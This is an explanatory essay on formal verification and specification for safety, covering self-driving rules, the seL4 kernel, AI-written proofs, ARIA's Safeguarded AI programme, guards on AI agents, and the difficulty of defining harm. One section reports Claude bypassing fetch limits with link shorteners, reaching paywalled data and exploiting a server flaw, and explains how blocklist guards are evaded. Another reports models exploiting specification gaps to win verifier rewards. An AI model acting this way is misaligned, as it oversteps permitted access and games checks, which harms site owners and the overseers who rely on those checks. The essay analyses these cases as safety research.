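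### When a car can't obey every rule

If a lorry unloading furniture blocks a narrow street and the only way past is across a solid line, a car that treats every rule as absolute would wait until the lorry left. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) observes that crossing the line in this situation would strictly break French traffic rules, but that nobody would blame a driver who did so safely after a reasonable wait.

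One solution is to rank the rules. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks", which score each possible manoeuvre by how badly it violates each rule. The car compares manoeuvres on the most important rule first, and considers a less important rule only if they tie on the more important ones. Bhuiyan and colleagues report that Censi's team tried this with 15 rules in three kinds of situation, including an unavoidable collision. The priorities would have to change from country to country.

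Ranking the rules works well when the order is obvious. If a child runs into the road and the next lane is empty, avoiding the child matters more than staying on the right side of a line. Ranking works less well when a stopped lorry blocks the lane. If "do not cross a solid line" ranks above "make progress", the car waits for as long as the lorry stays there, and if the order is reversed, it crosses at once. Neither order produces a reasonable wait, so someone has to add an exception and choose the waiting time, for example by allowing the car to cross after 60 seconds if the opposite lane is clear.

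Small probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose waiting another hour would reduce the chance of a collision from two in a billion to one in a billion. Under a strict ranking with collisions at the top, the car would wait, and by the same reasoning it might never set off. Designers can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal, but the threshold is another value judgement. A ranking makes these judgements visible and lets a machine apply them consistently, which is an improvement on leaving them implicit in training data.

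### What counts as a pedestrian

All these formulas refer to vehicles, lanes and people, but a car's cameras deliver only pixels. A proof about a planner, the software that chooses the car's movements, assumes that other software has identified these things correctly. Nobody has a formula that separates images that contain a pedestrian from those that don't. It would have to classify correctly someone pushing a bicycle, a child in a dinosaur costume and a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus. The meaning of "vehicle" is uncertain too. Westhofen and colleagues warn that an engineer might train a detector only on vehicles that run on roads, while a lawyer would count a tram as a vehicle.

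Developers therefore use training examples in place of a definition. Proofs of local robustness don't supply the missing definition. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that changes such as bad weather often don't correspond to any simple change in pixel values.

A planner can allow for small measurement errors. If the car may misjudge the gap by 2 metres and overestimate the front car's speed by half a metre per second, the safe gap in the RSS example grows from 56.5 to about 59.7 metres. But a larger margin doesn't help if the car fails to detect a pedestrian, because the planner keeps a distance only from objects the car has detected.

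As described earlier, Seshia and colleagues reply that engineers should specify the whole vehicle, for example by requiring a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give a similar specification for automatic emergency braking. If S is a set of known safe states, the braking system EB must satisfy

EB(S) ⊆ S

which means that braking from a state in S always leads to another state in S. Neither specification requires a definition of a pedestrian. This is a good answer to the objection that a safety specification for a car is impossible to write.

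To show that a particular car meets the specification, a developer needs evidence about how often perception fails, in which conditions, and whether a failure could lead to a crash. The evidence should also cover false detections. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers that produce misleading radar reflections, and a car that brakes hard for one may cause a crash behind it.

The specification also leaves out rules that depend on what an object is. A car must give way to a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but not to a parked motorcycle at the same distance. Jian and colleagues suspect that many of the cars that failed to give way represented other road users mainly as boxes to avoid and did not represent who had priority. Specifying the whole vehicle makes it possible to state a collision-avoidance rule without defining a pedestrian, but a rule about giving way still needs that definition.

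Seshia and colleagues suggest one of two promising ways to supply some of the missing evidence, which is for the car to check its own assumptions as it drives. In fog, for example, a car that can see only 50 metres must be able to stop within that distance, which limits it to just over 52 km/h with the reaction time and braking assumed above. To apply that limit, the car has to detect that it can see only 50 metres. In their experiments, Seshia and colleagues had extracted assumptions that a machine could monitor, but only in simple cases.

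Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using separate sensing systems. If each of two independent systems makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000, both will do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Developers could then test each system on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings, instead of testing the pair on billions of hours. Like the calculation for a warhead's two strong links, this one assumes that the two systems fail independently. If heavy rain causes dangerous errors in both systems in one hour out of a million, the combined failure rate is about 1,000 times higher than calculated.

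### Standards and the careful driver

Regulators use formulas for a few well-understood situations and broader judgement for the rest. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. It also sets a minimum following distance, which at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres. RSS with the values used above would require about 44 metres.

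When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a short delay. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the result is 1.35 seconds, or about 16 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in closer than that, the regulation doesn't require the automated car to avoid a collision.

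The regulation's guidance compares the system with a "competent and careful" human driver, and for certain motorway situations it models this driver mathematically. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at about 7.6 m/s². A test laboratory can use these figures to decide whether a collision was preventable, but they don't describe how a careful driver behaves outside a school at the end of the day. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to automated driving in general. It requires principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", but someone still has to decide what such a driver would do.

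For these broader questions, regulators increasingly rely on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. The American standard UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. The UN's forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a wider regulation for automated driving. The draft combines a safety case with tests, in-service monitoring and audits of the manufacturer. An RSS proof could support one step of a safety case. Other steps would have to cover perception, the assumed braking of other cars and sensor failure.

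### What crash records add

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called it naive to try to prove safety by counting miles driven. They estimated that showing a rate of one fatal accident in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the software would mean starting again. They also argued that simulation couldn't supply the missing evidence, because a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may not include how human drivers react to an odd manoeuvre by the next version.

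Data from robotaxi fleets have since made part of this argument out of date. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. This is strong evidence of safety for those cars on those roads. A proof about following distance could not establish as much, because the crash record includes the effects of missed pedestrians, strange weather and other drivers' reactions without anyone having to model them.

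Evidence about deaths takes longer to collect. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. With one death, it would need nearly 400 million. An average is also weak evidence of how safe the cars will be in a new city, in a snowy winter or after a software update that changes how they behave.

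Cars with a good crash record can also repeatedly break a simple rule. In 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses, and Waymo issued a software recall over cars that had passed them illegally. The rule "If a school bus is displaying its stop signal, do not pass" is easy to write in temporal logic. A monitor could have flagged each violation in test recordings before any child was hurt, provided that the perception system had detected the bus and its signal.

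A proof also covers situations that have never happened, and it carries over to a new version of the software if the verified part hasn't changed. But it doesn't show how often its assumptions fail, which fleet data can measure. Millions of hours of recordings can show how often the car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s², and on which roads. Regulators could use that figure to set the RSS limit and to estimate how often cars will meet a situation the proof doesn't cover.

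## Software and the agents that operate it

Many software requirements don't involve other people, whereas a proof about following distance depends on how hard other drivers brake. For example, "This program never reads past the end of a list" concerns only the program, and the programming language's definition specifies what each instruction does. In Jackson's notation, the requirement R is then almost the same as the specification S, and the environment assumptions E include little more than the assumption that the computer carries out instructions correctly.

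Software also meets most of the six conditions that make reactors suitable for formal specification. A specification can refer directly to any value in a program, without relying on a meter that may read low. Refusing a request or stopping the program is often a safe state. Software connected to the internet doesn't meet the condition about adversaries, but this matters less than it does on a road, because a proof that covers every possible input includes any an attacker would choose.

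*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for funding proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues that attacks made purely by sending data exploit behaviour that a program's designers did not intend, so a proof that confines the program to its specified behaviour would leave these attacks nothing to exploit. The argument does not cover phishing, bad configuration or tampering by suppliers. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't rely on tricking people or compromising suppliers account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of the total cost in place.

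### A sorting program that satisfies its specification

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification, where "out" is the program's output:

∀i, j: i < j → out[i] ≤ out[j]

or "for any two positions in the output, the earlier one never holds the larger number". This program satisfies it for every input:

sort(list) = [ ]

If a developer requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a verifier will accept a program that throws the list away and returns an empty one, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The developer forgot to require that the output have the same elements as the input.

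If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order and as long as the input, the program can return all zeros. If the output must also contain the same numbers as the input, the program can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The developer has to require that each number occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Together with the ordering rule, this leaves only one acceptable output for each list. The specification still doesn't limit how long the program runs or prevent it from sending the list to someone else.

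### An operating system under attack

Researchers have proved much larger programs correct. One of them is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system and the part that must run with full control of the processor. It decides which programs may use which memory and which may communicate. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that it has about 10,000 lines of C code and 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers proved that

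- the C code does what a separate formal description of the kernel specifies, which rules out common programming errors that attackers exploit;
- the kernel enforces the access rights it has been given;
- the kernel can be set up to stop information leaking between separate partitions;
- the processor instructions keep the meaning of the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

The rule about leaks is a hyperproperty, like the earlier requirement that electricity prices have no influence on the control rods.

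The kernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 more to prove correct, and the team spent another nine on its tools. ARIA's call gives a total of about 27. CompCert, the compiler that Framatome uses for reactor software, took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the specifications partly explain the difference. A compiler is correct if its output means the same as its input, but a kernel has no such short specification.

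DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme began by giving professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles and their documents and source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle, and took control of a small quadcopter from its operator in mid-flight.

Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it handles memory safely and drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. They also proved that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter. Without this liveness property, software that dropped every message would have met the specification. The attackers got the new source code and another six weeks, but could not break in by radio.

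In the next, harder test, the researchers put the critical software in one seL4 partition and unverified software, Linux and a camera application, in another. They gave the attackers full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if a first break-in had already succeeded. DARPA ran these tests on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Fisher and colleagues report that after six weeks the attackers had not escaped from their partition or disrupted either vehicle's operation. In one attack during a flight, the attackers destroyed the quadcopter's camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

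Later the researchers added a run-time guard that keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area. seL4 protects the guard from tampering, which keeps it independent of the controller, as such a guard must be. Malware loaded by a maintenance worker or hidden in a new camera could not make the helicopter leave the area.

Fisher led HACMS, so she is partly describing her own programme, but the attackers had a strong incentive to break in. Six weeks without a break-in is modest evidence by itself, but it is more persuasive alongside proofs that rule out whole classes of attack, as long as the proofs' assumptions hold.

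The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware, some start-up code, and devices that write directly to memory all behave correctly, and they exclude attacks that need physical access. In January 2018, researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in many processors that leaked data between programs through small differences in timing. A proof about C code could not have ruled out these leaks, because C doesn't define how long an instruction takes.

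Experience with CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, suggests that faults survive mainly in what a proof assumes. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his team had found in C compilers by testing them on random programs. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. The team used six years of processor time and found no bugs in the verified part that translates the code.

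### Proofs by AI

seL4 needed 48 lines of proof for each line of code, and AI can now write much of this kind of work. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small proof checker accepts or rejects each proof however the AI found it. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark ARIA's call cites, gave general-purpose models 12,504 formal specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those were 2025 models.

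In that benchmark, people had supplied the specifications. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) splits the full job into writing a specification from the user's request, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. A theorem prover can check the code and the proof automatically, but only once the specification captures what the user wanted.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) tested whether formal specifications help AI agents fix real problems in existing software. Agents that wrote their own specifications and proved their code against them did no better than agents that didn't. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share of problems solved rose from 85.0% to between 94.0 and 96.2%, depending on the verification tool, which removed 60 to 75% of the failures. Some of the gain may have come from information that the original problem reports left out, rather than from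 the formal language. In either case, the agents lacked an exact statement of what the code should do.

Even experts can take a long time to state a theorem formally. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that a team of mathematicians needed a month to express one key theorem in Lean before anyone could begin to prove it.

### Specifications by AI

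AI can also write specifications, and many of its errors resemble the one in the sorting example. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited specifications that Anthropic's Claude had written in Lean. Nearly all the errors were in meaning rather than form, and missing constraints were more common than wrong ones. A missing constraint is especially hard to notice because everything left in the specification is true of a correct program. The reference specifications also contained errors, though of different kinds.

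More capable models don't automatically write more faithful specifications. In one experiment in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications from a requirement in words and a program that violated it, so a faithful specification should have made verification fail. Stronger models wrote more specifications that the checker could read, and more that made verification fail. But many of these failures had causes other than the violation, such as an error in the specification, so the stronger models' specifications were not correspondingly more faithful. The same problem affects translation into temporal logic, where a well-formed formula can still allow behavior it should rule out.

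Developers can test a specification before they trust it. *AuXSpec* (2026) explains that researchers working in Lean have turned each test case into a small theorem. For the sorting program, one theorem would state that the specification accepts 1, 2, 3 as the output for 3, 1, 2, and another that it rejects the empty list. The developer's first specification would fail the second test. This method catches only the gaps that a person or model writes a test for, but a test for discarded data is easy to write and applies to many programs.

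Weak specifications are also a problem in training. Tan rewarded models for writing Dafny programs that passed the verifier, and their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of this gain came from models exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the tasks. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models respond to the verifier's error messages. On the stricter tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

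### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has put £59 million into the idea that AI and formal verification can strengthen each other, according to the web page for its programme, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, describes two original aims from early 2024. The first was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that demonstration to help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify what an AI proposes before it takes effect.

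The work had three strands, which were to build languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs, to train AI to use them, and to apply the results to physical systems.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the training strand shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon without ARIA's help, and thought he would probably have selected no team. ARIA instead expanded the tools strand from controlling physical systems to checking software and hardware as well. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

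ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA said on its web page that AI had advanced fast enough to falsify the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The physical projects were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but that demonstration is much less persuasive if anyone can get a dangerous model anyway. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

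Ammann says £18 million was moved from training to tools. One reason she gives for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Cybersecurity came first because the need was urgent and HACMS had shown that the approach could work.

The thesis also acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand. The programme therefore funds tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected should choose acceptable levels of risk.

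In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a proof checker gives AI feedback that is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Tan's models still cheated by exploiting gaps in the specifications. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but someone still has to make sure that the theorem being proved doesn't leave such gaps.

ARIA's £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals includes a safeguard against such gaps. Between three and six teams will build verified software, and a separate team will attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders get six weeks and the attackers get one. The builders spend the final week reviewing the attackers' report and choosing a new target with ARIA's programme team. The attackers can watch the development throughout, but they have only one week to attack, compared with six for the HACMS attackers. The first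 projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, but ARIA was still inviting applications from building teams that month in *Funded projects*.

ARIA's shift towards software fits the evidence on feasibility, since software requires the simplest environment models, but its stated reasons concern the speed of AI and the state of politics. ARIA did not report that the physical applications were impossible, and Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Researchers disagree about how much of that wider programme is achievable.

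### A rule that software can enforce

An AI agent acts by calling tools, for example to send an email, run a command or buy a ticket. The language model that chooses the calls is far too large to verify. But each call passes through ordinary software, which can check it before it runs, just as a shield checks a reactor controller's commands.

Suppose an invented travel agent may spend up to £500 at a time without asking. Its owner could write

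G (payment > 500 → approved)

or "always, a payment above £500 has approval". A guard inside the payment service can enforce this whatever the language model does, provided the agent has no other way to pay. The amount is a number in the request, and the approval is a record that the guard can look up. The guard needs no theory of what the agent is trying to do.

The approval has to name the payee and the amount, or approval for a £600 flight might also cover a £6,000 one. It also has to arrive through a channel that the agent cannot write to. The rule still lets the agent make ten payments of £400 in a row, so the guard could require approval whenever a payment would bring unapproved spending over the past 24 hours above £500.

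"Do nothing the user would object to" better describes what the owner wants, but no guard can enforce it, because a person's objections may depend on things that no system has recorded. An owner who wants a cheap flight may still object to one on Saturday because her sister is getting married that day. An agent that asked before every action would nearly satisfy the rule, but it would save her little work. Developers could train a second model to predict objections, which might help, but they would have no specification against which to verify its predictions. The owner can, however, turn particular objections into checkable rules, such as "never book a flight that leaves before 7 a.m."

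### Languages for such rules

Developers can write permissions in several languages. One is Amazon's Cedar, which other companies also use, and which lets developers state who may do what to which data. Tan reports that Amazon has formally verified Cedar, using a specification in Lean and rigorous tests that compare the specification with the program customers run. Developers can therefore have good reason to trust the software that applies the rules, but the rules may still be wrong.

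AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025, is a language for writing rules that constrain AI agents. Each rule specifies an event, conditions and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In the researchers' tests, such rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards.

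Rules can also stop an agent from doing useful work. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, protects agents against instructions that attackers hide in web pages or emails. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted text but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every tool call. For instance, it can block an email if the address came from an untrusted page. On a standard set of tasks, an unprotected agent completed 84%, while CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee in force. That drop seems acceptable for an agent with access to a bank account, but perhaps not for one that only looks up restaurants.

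### Keeping the rule and missing its purpose

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude had

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
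- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

A rule that blocks things by name can fail when the same thing has another name. Suppose a guard forbids an agent to fetch any address on a blocked list. A shortened link to a blocked page has a different address that isn't on the list, so the agent can read the page without ever breaking the rule. The guard's designers could check where each link finally leads, but the same information may also exist elsewhere. They could instead permit only a short list of approved sites, which is much harder to get around but also blocks every useful site that nobody thought to approve.

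The travel agent's rule, "no payment above £500 without approval", does not stop the agent from getting round a website's paywall to get data. The agent makes no payment, so it satisfies the rule. The owner wrote the rule to protect her own money, and it does not cover the website's interests.

Rules about forms are hard to write because the available names are too coarse. A search box and an official form can send a website the same kind of request. Blocking both makes the agent nearly useless, and allowing both permits the harmful case. The payment rule avoids this problem because the relevant fact, the amount, appears in the request. For forms, someone would have to label the sensitive ones, and the web has far too many to label them all.

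Anthropic chose a much simpler rule and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Engineers can state and enforce "no connection to the live web" without deciding which sites or forms are sensitive. But the rule also makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers use the model.

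The commands that Claude ran on someone else's server need a different remedy. A web request may look ordinary to a guard around the agent, because the flaw that turns it into a command is in the server's software. The server's owner can fix that flaw, and a proof that the server never runs a visitor's input as a command would hold for requests from any agent, including agents with no guard.

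## Harm, honesty and other requirements without an agreed definition

A rule about payments above £500 can be checked because the payment request includes the amount. Advice contains no equally clear sign of whether it is harmful, yet many people would list "the assistant never gives harmful advice" as the first requirement for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues use this requirement as their example of a specification that is hard to formalise.

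### Trying to define harmful advice

The simplest version treats harm as a feature of the text:

G ¬harmful(text)

or "always, the assistant's latest text is not harmful". A program could evaluate this if "harmful" meant, say, containing a phrase from a list. But suppose a user with a headache asks what to take, and the assistant recommends two 500-milligram paracetamol tablets. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could injure someone who has already taken eight that day, the usual maximum. The text is the same in both cases, so any test of the text alone is wrong about one of them. Letting the test read the whole conversation helps only if the user has mentioned the other tablets.

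The developers could instead define harm by its effects and require that no listener ends up worse off than if the assistant had said nothing. To check this, a verifier needs an environment model that covers the listener's body, what the listener will do with the advice, and what would have happened without it. Nobody can measure the difference afterwards either, because only one of the two outcomes occurs.

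Comparing a reply with silence is also a doubtful test of harm. If a user describes the signs of a stroke and the assistant replies with a remark about the weather, the user is no worse off than with no reply. In 2022, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published a formal definition of harm that leaves the standard of comparison open. Roughly, an action harms a person if, under a given causal model, it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some default. The remark about the weather is harmless if the default is the outcome of silence, but harmful if the default is the outcome of a competent doctor's advice. The second default would also make a good deal of well-meant advice from friends harmful. The definition is exact, but someone has to choose the default and decide how good each outcome is for the person, much as a regulator has to choose the front car's braking rate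 in the rule for following distance.

People may disagree about those choices even when they know all the facts. For example, they may disagree about whether the assistant did harm if it helped a healthy adult prepare for a dangerous climb, and the climber lost two toes to frostbite but was glad to have gone. Developers could write formulas for only the clear cases and leave the rest to human judgement. The team that formalised German motorway law did this with vague words. A proof about the clear cases would be useful, but doubtful cases would probably make up a much larger share of conversations than of motorway journeys.

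Another option is to forbid only advice that the assistant itself believes to be harmful:

G (says(a) → ¬believes(harmful(a)))

The verifier no longer needs a model of the listener, but it has to read beliefs from a network. The guard in *Safe-ROS*, the robot for nuclear sites, kept its beliefs as entries in an ordinary program, so a model checker could read them directly. A language model has no such entries. Researchers can use statements that people have labelled true or false to train a detector that infers, from the model's internal numbers, whether the model treats a statement as true. However, the detector may instead learn to predict what people would say. The two differ only where people are mistaken or ignorant, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases. This problem is known as eliciting latent knowledge. It was one of eight that specialists surveyed in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien,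 Dolan and colleagues, 2025) considered highly important but unlikely to yield to $10 million of research over two years.

Even perfect access to the assistant's beliefs would not rule out the paracetamol advice, because the assistant has no belief about tablets the user never mentioned. The proof about the robot had a similar limit, because it showed only that the guard believed the robot had stopped.

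Honesty raises the same difficulties. Checking that an assistant says only what is true requires facts about the world, and checking that it says only what it believes requires knowing what happens inside the network. Neither rule prevents the assistant from misleading someone with true statements, for example by reporting that it found no faults in a used car it never examined. Parts of honesty are still easy to check, since ordinary software can confirm that every quotation in an answer appears word for word in the cited document.

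### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if developers implemented it successfully. The paper does not assign the examples in the right-hand column to these levels, and some of them fit only roughly.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A reactor controller trained only to maximise output |
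| 1 | People judge safety by intuition | Deciding whether a car drove like a "careful and competent" human |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Do nothing the user would object to", with a second model to predict objections |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Power at or below 110%; no payment above £500 without approval |
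| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms | "Give way to pedestrians at a marked crossing", with a trained pedestrian detector |
| 5 | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | AI translations of Virginia's driving laws, if people had audited every formula |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties, which take great effort | The full specification of the seL4 kernel, though it covers only software |
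| 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | None |

The order reflects the value of success and not its likelihood. Most of the proofs that engineers rely on are at level 3. Developers can already write a rule against harmful advice at level 2, by asking one language model to judge another's answers. They can also reach level 4, by putting a trained harm detector inside a formula:

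G ¬(shown ∧ flagged)

The formula means the assistant never shows an answer the detector has flagged. A guard that blocks flagged answers satisfies the formula, and the proof is very short. All the protection depends on the detector, as it does when the system must detect pedestrians, but people agree much less about what counts as harm than about what counts as a pedestrian.

### How a good substitute goes bad

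The detector's verdict is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for harm. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people start aiming for it. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this to safety specifications. A proxy for harm may match people's judgement in normal use but can stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy.

Suppose an invented assistant drafts several answers to each question, and one draft in ten is harmful. A detector passes every harmless draft and catches 99% of the harmful ones, so one draft in 1,000 is harmful and gets through. The assistant then shows the user whichever remaining draft it expects to be most popular. Suppose also that the harmful drafts that get through are always the most popular, perhaps because they confidently tell people to stop taking an unpleasant medicine. If the assistant writes n drafts, the chance that the user sees a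 harmful answer is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Drafts for each question | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but a longer search is more likely to turn up one of its mistakes. The last figure would return to 0.1% only if the detector missed no more than about one harmful draft in 100,000, instead of one in 100. If popularity had nothing to do with harm, the chance would stay at about 0.1% however many drafts the assistant wrote. A developer who measures the detector's accuracy on typical answers therefore also needs to know what the assistant is optimising.

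Training is a much longer search of the same kind. For example, much of the improvement in Tan's models at writing verified programs came from gaps in the specifications. The verifier could correctly check every program against its specification and still reward programs that didn't do what was intended.

One response is to write a strict specification that is sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence or learn about the outside world. A system that met this requirement would do little damage, but an AI adviser is useful only if it influences what people do.

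### What people's choices leave open

Developers could also try to infer what counts as harm from people's choices. In reward learning, a program searches for a reward function (a score for each outcome) that explains the choices in its data. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit more than one reward function.

A small example shows why. Suppose a patient can end up cured, unchanged or seriously harmed, and researchers can watch the patient choose between any two of these outcomes as often as they like. The patient always prefers a cure to no change, and no change to serious harm. Both of these reward functions fit every choice:

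| Outcome | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Cured | 10 | 10 |
| Unchanged | 9 | 1 |
| Seriously harmed | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a treatment cures 80% of patients and seriously harms 20%. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8 under both functions. Leaving the patient alone scores 9 under A but only 1 under B, so the assistant should recommend the treatment only under B. Observing more choices of the earlier kind would not show which function is correct, because A and B predict the same choice every time.

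The researchers could ask about gambles instead. If a patient judges risks correctly and accepts a 20% risk of serious harm for an 80% chance of a cure, their choice does not fit function A. A patient who refuses may value their present health highly or may be overestimating the risk. A smoker who buys cigarettes every day may prefer smoking to better health, or may want to stop and keep failing. To tell such explanations apart, researchers have to assume how choices reflect what people want, and they cannot confirm that assumption from the choices alone. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many reward-learning methods are highly sensitive to it. Even a function that gives every outcome a score of zero is consistent with anything a person does, because it makes all choices equally good.

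An assistant can handle some of this ambiguity by keeping both functions and asking the patient when they conflict. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning builds on that idea by treating the AI and the person as partners who share a reward function that only the person knows, so the AI does best by asking questions and responding to correction. Designers still have to model how the person's answers relate to the person's preferences. Learned reward functions are usually neural networks, so a reviewer can't read one and notice a missing requirement, as they might with a formula.

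### How much of the world a proof needs

Even with an agreed definition of harm, a verifier would still need a model of the environment that includes people. In 2024 Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the most serious threats involve bodies and minds that nobody can model well enough. His example was the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal faults but had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis he cited, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

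Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson pointed to a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Google scientists needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson concluded that researchers would not soon be able to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless or that a chatbot will never misinform anyone.

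Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied that a model can be sound without being exact. In her view, researchers could show that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without having to simulate a patient for years. This is the same kind of reasoning as assuming that reactor power may rise at any rate up to 2 points a second.

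Ammann's reply establishes that a proof needs much less than the complete simulation Dickson had in mind. But her rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and it covers only infection. She accepts that the whole scheme is too hard for current technology. She considers natural language too open a domain for a formal specification of safety, so she does not extend the argument to chatbots and largely agrees with Dickson about the assistant that must never give harmful advice.

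Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, doubts that sound models will be useful even in many of the areas where Ammann is hopeful. He expects their bounds to be true but too loose to prove anything of interest outside well-understood, closed domains. For example, a model that includes every possible listener has to include people who misread any sentence or act on it in any way. No advice is safe for all of them, so only a silent assistant would pass. The model of the invented reactor had the same problem when it allowed power to rise by 20 points a second.

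Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that a world model and a safety specification only replace one problem with another, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly which threats matter and why. His objection puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a useful bound for an open domain, but it is a prediction and does not show that such bounds are impossible. A list of threats also gives no assurance about threats nobody thought of. Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification to be one of several approaches.

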